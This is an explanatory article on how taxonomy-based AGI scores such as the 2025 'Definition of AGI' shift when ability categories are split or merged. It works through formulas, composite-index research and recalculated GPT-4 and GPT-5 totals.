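# How AGI scores depend on the way abilities are split or merged into categories

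## What is a taxonomy-based AGI score, and what are its categories?

An AGI score is a percentage that measures how close an AI system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the all-round mental competence that people have. An evaluator tests the system on a fixed list of abilities, gives it a mark for each and averages the marks, with 100% defined as AGI. A taxonomy-based score takes its list from psychologists' existing classification of human abilities.

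The best-known example is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which uses ten categories and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%. Two of the categories concern long-term memory. GPT-5 earned 0% for storing new information and 40% for retrieving what it already knows. If these two were merged into a single category and their scores averaged to 20%, GPT-5 would score 61% across the resulting nine categories, even though every test result would be the same.

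Psychologists have been arguing over questions like that for about a century, and the list of ten grew out of their answers.

### How psychologists sort abilities

Their main tool is factor analysis. A researcher gives many different tests to many people and works out how strongly each pair of tests correlates. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, but some pairs go together much more closely than others. According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, the closeness can come from shared material (both tests use words, say) or from a shared mental operation (both tests involve memorising, one with words and the other with pictures). Factor analysis tries to reproduce the whole pattern of correlations from a small number of unobserved dimensions, the factors. It treats each person's result on a test as a weighted sum:

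result = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + a remainder peculiar to that test

A test's loading on a factor measures how good an indicator of that factor the test is. Factor analysis produces factors without names. The researcher names each one by deciding what the tests that load heavily on it have in common.

*Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) analyzes 46 tests taken by 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19. All 46 loaded on one general factor, with loadings from .25 to .86, and ten further factors accounted for what it did not explain. A test of working out the rule behind a concept had the highest loading (.54) on one of the ten, and McGrew interprets that factor as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He interprets another as visual processing because its main loadings came from two spatial tests.

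In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published this kind of analysis for hundreds of existing datasets. He arranged the factors in three levels, or strata. Researchers later combined his scheme with an older one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. A puzzle from Raven's Progressive Matrices can illustrate all three levels. The test-taker sees a grid of figures with one missing and has to pick the figure that completes the pattern.

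- Solving it takes induction, which means finding a rule from examples. Induction is a narrow ability, at stratum I. CHC has more than 80 of these, and reading speed and associative memory are two others.
- Induction belongs to fluid reasoning, a broad ability at stratum II. *Intelligence across humans and machines* puts two more narrow abilities under the same heading, deduction (CHC's term is "general sequential reasoning") and quantitative reasoning.
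- Fluid reasoning, like all the other broad abilities, correlates with general ability, or *g*, which sits alone at stratum III.

The middle level is the one that matters for AGI scores, and it is also the least settled. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* puts the number of broad abilities at about eight, while *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that leading CHC experts see support for perhaps as many as 20. Anyone who borrows a list of broad abilities therefore has to choose which one to use. The top level is also disputed. Horn thought *g* was a statistical by-product, while Carroll thought it probably reflected something real in the brain. This disagreement is one reason McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

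### The October 2025 score

Hendrycks and colleagues start from an informal definition. AGI is AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth, and the authors want both, so a system that is brilliant at mathematics and hopeless elsewhere should score badly. They then pick ten categories based on CHC broad abilities and give each one 10% of the total. Their reason for the equal weights is to favour breadth, though they allow that other weightings could be reasonable. The total is therefore a plain average:

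AGI score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀) / 10

Here each c is the percentage of the available points that the system earned in one category.

The weights within each category are less even. The paper divides each category into two to ten sub-abilities, 47 in all, and fixes in advance how many of the category's ten points each is worth. For memory retrieval, six points go to fluency, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, and four go to not making things up. The table below lists every sub-ability with its points and the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, using figures from the paper's third version. The first version gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, including five points for working memory instead of four.

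| Category | Sub-abilities: points available (earned by GPT-4, GPT-5) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | commonsense 2 (2, 2); science 2 (2, 2); social science 2 (2, 2); history 2 (2, 2); culture 2 (0, 1) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | letters and words 1 (0, 1); reading comprehension 3 (2, 3); writing 3 (3, 3); English usage 3 (1, 3) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic 2 (2, 2); algebra 2 (1, 2); geometry 2 (0, 2); probability 2 (1, 2); calculus 2 (0, 2) | 4 | 10 |
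| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2 (0, 2); induction 4 (0, 2); theory of mind 2 (0, 2); planning 1 (0, 1); adaptation 1 (0, 0) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | textual 2 (2, 2); auditory 2 (0, 0); visual 4 (0, 1); cross-modal 2 (0, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | associative 4 (0, 0); meaningful 3 (0, 0); verbatim 3 (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6 (4, 4); avoiding hallucinations 4 (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
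| Visual processing | perception 4 (0, 2); generation 3 (0, 2); reasoning 2 (0, 0); spatial scanning 1 (0, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | phonetic coding 1 (0, 0); speech recognition 4 (0, 4); voice 3 (0, 2); rhythm 1 (0, 0); musical judgment 1 (0, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing, number facility 1 each (1, 1); perceptual search, perceptual comparison, simple reaction time, choice reaction time, inspection time, comparison speed, pointer movement 1 each (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
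| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, so their totals don't measure today's best systems. The results are still useful as a worked example because they are so uneven. GPT-5 has full marks in two categories, nine out of ten in a third, and zero in memory storage. Averaging two categories into one can change the total only if marks differ across categories.

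The scoring rules vary from test to test. In science, an AI gets one point for each of physics, chemistry and biology in which it earns the top mark on the American Advanced Placement exams, up to two points. Induction is tested with Raven's matrices, presented once in words and once as pictures. On each version, an AI gets no points below the human median, one point from the median to the 90th percentile, and two points above that. On each speed test, it gets a point if it at least matches the average well-educated adult. The memory-storage tests must take place in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experience, so that a system can't pass by keeping everything in its current context.

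Some of these steps are large. An AI gets two points if it is proficient at one of the five visual perception tasks, and the other two only if it is proficient at all five, so a system that can do four gets the same score as a system that can do one. The paper also specifies what to test without providing a fixed dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to run the tasks by hand with the best tests available at the time, and accept that different graders could give different scores. So the 57% is somewhat uncertain even if the categories stay the same.

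The categories also overlap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for textual working memory, although GPT-5 handles long texts much better. That improvement was counted under reading comprehension, which includes a test on document-length text. Visual working memory is worth four points, against two each for textual and auditory, partly because other categories already test some textual and auditory working memory.

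### How the ten categories relate to CHC

The paper's appendix names the CHC broad abilities to which each category is closest. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, worked out a similar correspondence, because they wanted to put AI and human abilities into one mathematical model. They compare the ten categories with an older list by McGrew that has 16 broad abilities. Putting the two accounts together gives this:

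| Broad abilities in McGrew's older list | Category in the AGI score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge; domain-specific knowledge | General knowledge | merged |
| Reading and writing ability | Reading and writing | none |
| Quantitative knowledge | Mathematics | none |
| Fluid reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | none |
| Short-term memory | Working memory | none |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Long-term memory storage; long-term memory retrieval | split |
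| Visual processing | Visual processing | none |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | none |
| Cognitive processing speed; decision speed and reaction time; to a lesser extent psychomotor speed | Speed | merged |
| Smell; touch; kinesthetic abilities; psychomotor abilities | (no category) | left out |

The rows marked "none" need qualification. Mathematics, for instance, also draws on deduction, which falls under fluid reasoning in CHC and is tested again under on-the-spot reasoning in the AGI score.

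The AGI score has ten categories, and the older list has ten main abilities if we leave out the six that are sensory, motor or specific to a field of knowledge. The two sets differ, though. The AGI score splits the older list's single long-term memory ability into two and merges its two main kinds of speed into one, so the total stays at ten.

McGrew describes a recent revision of CHC that had already split the old memory ability into learning new material and retrieving it fluently, on evidence that the two are distinct in people. McGrew is one of the AGI paper's 33 authors, so it's no surprise that the paper follows the newer version. It is harder to explain from CHC alone why the paper uses the fine division for memory and a coarser one elsewhere. CHC has separate broad abilities for processing speed and for reaction and decision speed, and the paper's appendix lists both as related to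 its single speed category. The paper also merges the two kinds of knowledge. Listing all of these abilities separately would give 12 categories, or 13 with psychomotor speed. Keeping the mergers and also recombining memory would give nine. Any of these could be called a CHC list with about as much right as the paper's list of ten.

The paper doesn't argue for its particular mergers, though each one changes how much the abilities involved count toward the score. There may be good practical reasons for them. Ten is a convenient number of categories, and several for speed may have seemed too many because fast responses are among the less interesting things about a computer.

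*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)*, a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, rates scores like this one highly on breadth because earlier psychological theory fixes the ten areas in advance. Nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing which areas a system is good at. This is an advantage over definitions that people adjust as they go along, but the theory fixed the areas only loosely. The paper treats adapting the tests and setting the weights as separate choices, which evaluators made for AI and ought to disclose. Counting memory as two categories and speed as one is also a choice evaluators made, and since every category gets 10%, it is a choice about weights as well.

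### Grain and coverage

People can disagree about a list of categories in two ways. They can disagree about coverage, meaning what the list should include, for example whether a general intelligence needs a sense of touch. They can also agree on every test but disagree about grain, meaning how finely those tests are divided into categories. Regrouping splits or merges categories without changing the tests or their results, so it changes only the grain.

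The October 2025 score involves choices about both coverage and grain. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators, which is a choice about coverage. Putting all their speed tests in one category is a choice about grain. Their project page also groups the ten categories under four broader headings: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. Averaging over those four would be another regrouping.

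Regrouping abilities and changing which ones are covered also affect the score differently. Merging memory storage with retrieval raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%, and the storage tests it failed still count, but for less. Dropping memory storage instead would remove those tests and raise the score to 63%. Jolakoski and colleagues found the same difference with another index, which compares GPT-5 with a human baseline. They leave out vision and hearing and condense the other eight of the ten categories into two, fluid ability (reasoning on new problems) and crystallized ability (accumulated knowledge). GPT-5 scores 0.54 of the baseline when both memory categories are grouped under crystallized ability, 0.66 when they are regrouped under fluid ability, and 0.72 when they are left out.

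Other scores built on CHC differ from the October 2025 score in both coverage and grain, which makes them hard to compare. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS (2026)* proposes a measure of generality with five areas. Four are cognitive (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning) and the fifth is sensory and motor ability. Each gets a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. The average of the four cognitive marks makes up half the total and the sensorimotor mark makes up the other half, so each cognitive area counts for an eighth. A chatbot with no body and perfect cognitive marks would get 50%, whereas it would lose nothing in the October 2025 score for lacking a body. This difference is mostly about coverage, but grain also matters because the four cognitive areas are grouped into one half. If the five areas had equal weights, the chatbot would get 80%.

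The two kinds of change are easy to confuse in the case of emotional intelligence. The newer revision of CHC that McGrew describes also adds it as a separate broad ability. The AGI score has no such category, but it includes some of the content in three others: cognitive empathy under commonsense knowledge, reading facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. Moving those existing items into an eleventh category would be regrouping. Adding new emotional-intelligence tests to that category would change the coverage as well, and a reader could not tell from the new total alone how much of the difference came from each change.

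## What does splitting or merging a category do to the weights?

In a plain average of n categories, each category has weight 1/n. Changing the number of categories therefore changes every weight, including the weights of categories that were not split or merged.

### Splitting

Call the average S, so that the n scores add up to nS. Suppose an evaluator splits a category with score s into m parts, and the parts' scores average to s. There are now n + m − 1 categories. The parts add m × s to the sum, where the old category added only s, so

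new total = (nS + (m − 1)s) / (n + m − 1)

Subtracting S gives the change in the total:

change from splitting = (m − 1)(s − S) / (n + m − 1)

If a test with n equally weighted categories splits one of them into m categories and weights all the resulting categories equally, the total weight of the split material rises from 1/n to m/(n + m − 1). The weight of each other category falls from 1/n to 1/(n + m − 1).

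Suppose a system scores 90% for knowledge, 70% for mathematics, 60% for reasoning and 20% for memory. Its average is 60%. If the evaluator splits memory into short-term memory (30%) and long-term memory (10%), the average falls to 52%, because memory's weight rises from 25% to 40%. If the evaluator instead splits knowledge into science (100%) and history (80%), the average rises to 66%. Splitting reasoning would leave the average at 60%, because reasoning was already at the average.

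Splitting a category lowers the total score if the category scores below the average, and raises it if the category scores above. The further the category is from the average, the larger the change. Splitting it into more parts moves the total further in the same direction. If memory were split into ten parts, it would have 77% of the weight, and the imaginary system would score 32%. However many parts memory is split into, the total can't fall below memory's own score of 20%.

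In a score with ten categories, splitting one category in two moves the total by an eleventh of the gap between that category and the average. The largest possible change is 8.2 points, for a system with full marks in nine categories and zero in the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about such a system. They write that an AI could have an AGI score of 90% and 0% for memory storage, and be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The 90% itself depends on storage being one category. The same AI would score 82% if storage were two categories, and 75% if each of the paper's three storage sub-abilities were a category.

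The formula assumes that the plain average of the parts equals the old score, s, which isn't always true. In the October 2025 score, the two parts of memory retrieval are worth six points and four. As separate categories they would count equally, so a split would also change their relative weights. If the plain average of the parts is p instead of s, the total changes by a further m(p − s)/(n + m − 1).

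### Merging

Now suppose the evaluator merges two categories with scores a and b and gives the new category their average. The sum of the scores falls by (a + b)/2 and the number of categories falls by one, which gives

change from merging = (S − (a + b)/2) / (n − 1)

Merging two of n equally weighted categories changes their combined weight from 2/n to 1/(n − 1). In a ten-category score, their combined weight drops from 20% to 11.1%, and the weight of each of the other eight rises from 10% to 11.1%.

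Merging reasoning with memory in the imaginary system replaces 60% and 20% with a single 40%, and the total rises from 60% to 66.7%. Merging knowledge with mathematics lowers the total to 53.3%. Merging knowledge with memory, the best category with the worst, raises it only to 61.7%. Those two scores are 70 points apart, but the formula uses only their average, 55%, which is close to the overall average of 60%. The same formula accounts for the four points that GPT-5 gained when its two memory categories became one. They averaged 20% against a total of 57%, and a ninth of that 37-point gap is 4.1.

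### What regrouping cannot change

As long as every test keeps some weight, a system scores 100% if and only if it gets full marks on every test, however the tests are grouped. Likewise, it scores 0% if and only if it gets zero on every test. People who accept the same tests but disagree about how finely to group them must therefore agree about which systems have reached AGI, though they can still disagree about how far away the others are.

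Regrouping also doesn't change the total for a system that gets the same result on every test. A system with 57% on every test scores 57% overall, whether there are three categories or thirty. If the results differ, regrouping can change the total, but only within the range between the system's worst test result and its best.

Regrouping also cannot put system B ahead of system A if A does at least as well on every test, because it only changes how much each of A's leads counts. Economists have studied this question for indices such as the older version of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which averaged health, education and living standards with equal weights. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) proved that a ranking stays the same under every possible set of weights only if the leader is at least as good on every dimension. Otherwise,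 putting all the weight on a dimension where the other side is ahead reverses the order.

Nobody would put all the weight on one category deliberately. But a single split can be enough, as it is for these two imaginary systems:

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Reasoning | Memory | Total | Total with memory split in two | Total with knowledge split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 20 | **60** | 52 | 66 |
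| System B | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | **55** | 54 | 56 |

A leads by five points with four categories. Splitting memory into two categories would put A two points behind, while splitting knowledge instead would put it ten points ahead. Merging knowledge with mathematics would produce a tie at 53.3%.

Splitting a category into m parts puts B ahead of A once m − 1 is greater than n × (A's lead in the total) / (B's lead in the split category). Here that is 4 × 5/30, or 0.67, so one extra category is enough. If A led by 20 points overall, the evaluator would need to split memory into at least four parts, and there might not be enough separate memory tests for that.

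Foster and his co-authors also propose a measure of how secure a ranking is. They mix the original weights with a second set and find the largest share the second set can have without reversing the order, whatever weights it contains. For two systems, this share is the leader's overall margin divided by the sum of that margin and the trailing system's biggest lead in any category. For A and B it is 5/(5 + 30), or 14%.

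Splitting one of n equally weighted categories into m mixes weights in this way. The old weights keep a share of n/(n + m − 1), and the rest goes to the split category. Splitting one of four categories in two moves a share of 20% to that category, more than the 14% that A's lead can withstand. With ten categories the share is 9%, so any lead with a security above 9% survives splitting any one category in two. When Foster and colleagues applied the measure to that version of the Human Development Index, a significant proportion of the comparisons between countries held under all weights, but many among the top ten countries were not very secure.

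A system that is ahead in every category can still fall behind if a regrouping moves part of one category into another. Suppose reasoning consists of number puzzles and word puzzles, and mathematics consists of calculation. System C gets 90% on number puzzles, 20% on word puzzles and 50% on calculation, and system D gets 40%, 60% and 50%. C is ahead in reasoning (55% to 50%), level in mathematics, and ahead in total (52.5% to 50%). CHC theory places quantitative reasoning under fluid reasoning, but number puzzles could reasonably go under mathematics instead. C's total would then be 45% and D's 52.5%.

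### Regrouping real test results

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, report a rare case of the same AI results averaged at several grains. They gave eight AI models 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, and counted a question as solved if a model got it right in at least one of three attempts. The questions fall into seven categories, which divide further into 21 abilities. One can average over questions, over categories or over abilities, and the weights come out very differently:

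| Category | Questions | Weight, averaging over questions | Weight, averaging over 7 categories | Weight, averaging over 21 abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 1,318 | 45.8% | 14.3% | 23.8% |
| Shapes and charts | 722 | 25.1% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Recognising meaning | 201 | 7.0% | 14.3% | 23.8% |
| Fine discrimination | 181 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Understanding space | 172 | 6.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
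| Grounding (mostly counting) | 164 | 5.7% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Visual tracking | 118 | 4.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

All eight models got their lowest total when Su and colleagues averaged over the seven categories. This is at least partly because grounding, every model's worst category, has its greatest weight under that grouping. Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking dropped the most, from 32.4% by question to 26.2% by category.

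These results also show why it matters whether the scores of a category's parts average to the category's score. Another model, Qwen-3.8-Max, got 31.1% in grounding because 131 of the 164 questions were about counting, and it solved only 22.9% of those. It got 63.6% on the other 33. Averaging over abilities gives the two sets equal weight, which would raise its grounding score to about 43%.

The eight models ranked in the same order all three times, though other weights could have changed the order. GPT-6 Astra always came first, but Qwen-3.8-Max scored higher in reading text (62.7% to 58.0%) and in recognising meaning. GPT-6 Astra's lead was 4.8 points when averaged over categories and 1.7 points when averaged over questions, where reading text makes up nearly half the total.

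*GENEB* (2026) compares 40 AI models for genetic data, and regrouping its tasks changed the models' ranking only slightly. Its main score averages over 13 categories so that the 30 tasks about one type of chemical modification don't dominate. Averaging over tasks instead gives a ranking that has a rank correlation of 0.988 with the first, and two of the top five models swap places. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for finding the right set of instructions for an AI agent, and its winner depends on the weights. With the same predictions, one method leads when a certain group of queries has zero weight, and another leads when that group has half the weight or more.

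People mostly use benchmarks like these to decide which model is better, so a shift of a few points that affects every model matters little. Such a shift matters more for an AGI score because people also read the score as a distance from 100%. Even if the ranking is stable, it doesn't show whether a system is 26% or 32% of the way there.

### Double counting in composite indices

Statisticians who rank countries on innovation or human development face the same problem when they combine many indicators into a single composite index. Their standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever the method, and points out that weighting indicators equally is still a choice of weights. If every indicator counts equally, a group with more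 indicators has more weight in the index.

The October 2025 AGI score avoids that imbalance by giving each category the same weight. If its 47 sub-abilities counted equally instead, speed, which has ten, would make up 21% of the total, and memory retrieval, which has two, would make up 4%. But equal category weights also mean that a test counts for less if it shares its category with many others.

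The handbook also warns about double counting. If two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing gets a total weight of w₁ + w₂. Builders often respond by dropping one indicator or reducing both weights. The handbook cautions against doing this mechanically, since different measures of the same broad subject almost always correlate to some extent. In its example, an index of how ready businesses are for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. These may be two measures of the same fact, or going online and setting up a website may be separate steps that both deserve credit. The handbook says the correlation alone can't decide this, and that builders also have to think about what the index is supposed to capture. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards*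 likewise tells builders to consider whether their weights should allow for correlations, but doesn't say they always should.

Some AI scoring methods openly count the same result more than once. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines public benchmarks into scores for different kinds of financial work, and a benchmark that appears under three kinds of work affects all three scores, with no correction. The AGI score also has some double counting. An AI that can't see loses the ten points for visual processing and another four for visual working memory, and it may lose more under speed, where several tests use images. Vision therefore has an implicit weight of at least 14%, even though its category has 10%.

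### Testing the structure of an index

The handbook advises builders to recompute an index under other reasonable choices and report how much the rankings change. It suggests varying the indicators, the treatment of missing data, the scaling, the weights and the method of averaging, but it doesn't list regrouping the indicators.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) does report a test of something close to it. The index ranks 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI, using 38 indicators arranged in a grid. The rows are five subject areas, such as labour and skills. The columns are three "pillars": government policy (weighted 60%), the work of civil society organisations (10%), and background conditions such as the rule of law (30%). The five areas count equally, as do indicators in the same cell.

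This grid produces some implicit weights that probably nobody would choose directly. Compliance with labour rights shares its cell with one other indicator and makes up 3% of the total before any penalties. Cybersecurity shares its cell with four others and makes up 1.2%. Labour rights therefore count two and a half times as much as cybersecurity because of the number of indicators in each cell, which may or may not match their relative importance for responsible AI.

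The index's second edition also merged two pillars from the first, government frameworks and government actions, into the policy pillar. Together, the two had 80% of the weight in the first edition. If both editions had weighted their three pillars equally, the merger would have cut the joint weight of these two areas from 67% to 33%. Instead, the team set the weights explicitly. For the first edition, each member divided 100 points among the pillars, and for the second, the team kept government policy as the largest part, at 60%. Merging categories therefore need not change weights by accident if someone sets the weights separately. The revisions still made the two editions' totals hard to compare, and Adeleke and colleagues compare only matching pieces of evidence, such as whether a country has a policy on a given subject.

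An independent audit compared 47 alternative rankings to see how much the team's choices mattered, using an adapted version of the Joint Research Centre's auditing software. Most kept the grid and varied the scaling, the weights or the method of averaging, but four ignored the grid and combined the indicators directly. The countries at the top and bottom hardly moved, but Adeleke and colleagues conclude that the index's structure, weights and method of averaging had an important effect on a few countries, especially in the middle. Even among the rankings that used simple rescaling, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

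We can't tell from the test how much of this came from the grouping, because the four rankings that ignored the grid also replaced each country's scores with its ranks, which discards the size of the gaps between countries. Adeleke and colleagues also excluded all four from the range of plausible ranks they published for each country. China, for example, is 42nd with a published range of 40th to 72nd, and that range is based only on rankings that use the grid.

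## How much do the published scores change under other groupings?

The marks that Hendrycks and colleagues published are enough to calculate what GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have scored with a different list of categories. Apart from the published totals, the figures below are original calculations. All the categories in a list have equal weight, and a merged category's score is the plain mean of its parts.

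As percentages, GPT-5's ten marks add up to 570, and 570 / 10 = 57. GPT-4's add up to 270.

Merging knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one category replaces GPT-5's three marks (90, 100 and 100) with their mean, 96.7. The sum of its marks falls from 570 to 376.7 and the number of categories falls from ten to eight, so the total becomes 47.1%. The other rows of this table are calculated the same way.

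| Grouping | Categories | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 | 570 / 10 = **57.0** | 270 / 10 = **27.0** |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 550 / 9 = **61.1** | 250 / 9 = **27.8** |
| Storage, retrieval and working memory merged | 8 | 516.7 / 8 = **64.6** | 230 / 8 = **28.8** |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged | 8 | 376.7 / 8 = **47.1** | 150 / 8 = **18.8** |
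| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged; storage and retrieval merged | 7 | 356.7 / 7 = **51.0** | 130 / 7 = **18.6** |
| Speed split into task speed and reaction speed | 11 | 600 / 11 = **54.5** | 300 / 11 = **27.3** |
| Speed and knowledge both split | 12 | 685 / 12 = **57.1** | 370 / 12 = **30.8** |
| The same, with pointer movement separate | 13 | 685 / 13 = **52.7** | 370 / 13 = **28.5** |
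| Approximation of Carroll's eight abilities | 8 | 386.7 / 8 = **48.3** | 170 / 8 = **21.3** |
| The project page's four headings | 4 | 214.17 / 4 = **53.5** | 105 / 4 = **26.3** |
| Every sub-ability weighted equally | 47 | 2,525 / 47 = **53.7** | 1,266.7 / 47 = **27.0** |

GPT-5 scores between 47% and 65% under these regroupings, and GPT-4 between 19% and 31%. Most of the regroupings change GPT-5's total by more than the one-point correction between versions of the paper did.

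GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 under all of these groupings because it did at least as well on every sub-ability. Its lead is 30 points in the published score, 36 with all the memory categories merged, and 24 with thirteen categories.

### Which of these lists are reasonable?

There is a precedent for merging memory storage with retrieval, since older versions of CHC treated them as one ability. But the two are at least as distinct in GPT-5 as they are in people. GPT-5 can quickly list uses for a pencil (retrieval), but it can't remember yesterday's conversation (storage). Merging working memory with them too is harder to defend, because CHC lists normally keep short-term and long-term memory separate.

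Merging knowledge, literacy and mathematics lowers GPT-5's score the most, by almost ten points. CHC lists usually separate these abilities, and many people read well but are bad at mathematics. The separation is less obvious for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues name the three together as areas where models do well by drawing on vast training data. If they have a common cause, the published score arguably counts one strength three times. But a common cause doesn't make them the same ability, and GPT-4 scored 80%, 60% and 40% in them, so they didn't improve at the same rate.

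Splitting speed into task speed and reaction speed follows CHC theory. Here, task speed includes reading, writing, arithmetic, searching and comparing, and both models score 60% on it. Both score zero on reaction speed, which includes the other five tests.

The lists of 12 and 13 categories split knowledge as well as speed, both of which the paper merges, so they are probably the closest to current CHC lists. With 12 categories, GPT-5 scores 57.1%, almost exactly the published figure. The match is a coincidence, because splitting knowledge, a strong category, raises the total by about as much as splitting speed lowers it. The split of knowledge is also debatable. It separates commonsense and culture from science, social science and history, but CHC's "domain-specific knowledge" means specialist knowledge, and these tests mostly cover what people learn at school.

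Going from 12 categories to 13 shows how much a very small category can distort the score. The added category, psychomotor speed, has only one test, which is moving a mouse pointer. That test is worth 1% of the total in the published score but 7.7% as its own category, and the change lowers GPT-5's score by 4.4 points.

This grouping only approximates Carroll's eight abilities, because his categories came from different tests. It merges knowledge, literacy and mathematics into crystallized ability, combines working memory with memory storage, and includes both of Carroll's kinds of speed. Vision, hearing, reasoning and retrieval are unchanged. GPT-5 scores close to 47.1% because merging the three academic categories affects the result most.

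The calculation uses the four headings on the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues. It puts knowledge, literacy and mathematics under acquired knowledge; vision and hearing under perception; reasoning and the three memory categories under central executive; and speed under output. This assignment is inferred from the names. Moving retrieval to acquired knowledge, which would also be reasonable, would lower GPT-5's total from 53.5% to 49.8%. Either way, speed would have a quarter of the weight, which few people would choose if asked directly.

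Weighting all 47 sub-abilities equally is the easiest of these groupings to reject. The paper deliberately gives them different numbers of points, and speed accounts for ten of the 47 only because its tests are small.

### Moving tests between categories

Tests can also move between categories while the total stays at ten. Tests that use pictures are the obvious candidates, since they appear in several categories. GPT-5 lost three points in reasoning, two of them on induction, which the paper tests with Raven's matrices in words and in pictures. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that top models score 15 to 40 points better on these puzzles when they get a text description instead of the image. They also describe an engineer's test with ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles, in which models did much worse when a puzzle was enlarged without changing its logic. They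 conclude that the remaining weakness is probably in perception rather than reasoning.

If they are right, the picture version of Raven's matrices belongs under vision, and arguably so does visual working memory. Moving both there, with their points, would raise GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 87.5% and its working memory score from 40% to 50%, and lower its vision score from 40% to 31%. The total would rise to 58.9%, a small change for a fairly large rearrangement, because the drop in vision partly offsets the gains in the other two categories.

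### All 115,975 groupings

There are 115,975 ways to divide ten categories into groups, including keeping them all separate and putting them all together. Across these groupings, GPT-5's total ranges from 31.7% to 82.5% and GPT-4's from 9.0% to 52.1%.

The groupings that give GPT-5 its highest and lowest scores are absurd. It gets 82.5% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics remain three categories and everything else goes into a fourth, so that hearing, planning, memory and mouse movement together count for as much as mathematics. It gets 31.7% if memory storage is one category and the other nine abilities are the second. Most of the groupings in between are no better, because they merge abilities such as rhythm and calculus, or reaction time and reading, for no psychological or practical reason. The full range is therefore not a margin of error, since it only shows how far an average can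 move when the categories change.

The two ranges overlap, but only because they compare GPT-5 under one grouping with GPT-4 under another.

A smaller change is to merge just two categories. There are 45 ways to do this, and GPT-5's score ranges from 52.2% (merging literacy and mathematics, the two categories in which it has perfect scores) to 61.7% (merging memory storage with speed). Merging storage with retrieval, which is among the easiest mergers to justify, gives 61.1%, one of the highest scores.

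The average over all 115,975 groupings is exactly 57% for GPT-5 and 27% for GPT-4, the same as the published scores. This match doesn't support the published scores, because it would happen with any list of categories. No category has a special place in the complete set of groupings, so each category's weight averages 10%, and the average total must equal the plain mean of the ten category scores. Starting from nine categories, with storage and retrieval already merged, would give GPT-5 an average of 61.1% by the same argument, so we can't use the average to choose which list to start from.

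The ten categories already group together 47 sub-abilities. GPT-5 got full marks on 21 of these and nothing on 18. If we could group them however we liked, we could get a total of 96.2% by giving each of the 21 successes its own category and putting everything else in one more. Doing the same with the 18 failures gives 4.6%. The published marks alone are therefore compatible with almost any total, and we can narrow the range only by judging which abilities belong together.

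### Reducing ten categories to two

The two-part index that Jolakoski and colleagues built for their model of how AI use affects human thinking puts reasoning, working memory and speed in the fluid group. Knowledge, literacy, mathematics and both kinds of long-term memory go in the crystallized group. GPT-5 then has

fluid: (7 + 4 + 3) / 30 = 46.7%

crystallized: (9 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 4) / 50 = 66.0%

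The mean of the two group scores is 56.3%. With the same grouping, GPT-4 would score 16.7% on the fluid group and 44.0% on the crystallized group, for a mean of 30.3%. Because the groups have equal weight but different sizes, each fluid category counts for a sixth of the total and each crystallized category for a tenth.

Jolakoski and colleagues combine the groups with a formula borrowed from IQ scoring instead of taking the plain mean. The formula assumes that the two abilities have a correlation of 0.65 and multiplies the distance from 100 by about 1.1, which turns 56.3 into 51.9. Dividing by 95.7, the model's value for an unaided human, gives the ratio of 0.54 mentioned earlier. They note that this is close to the published 57% but that the two figures measure different things, and they call theirs a calibration of the model, not a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence.

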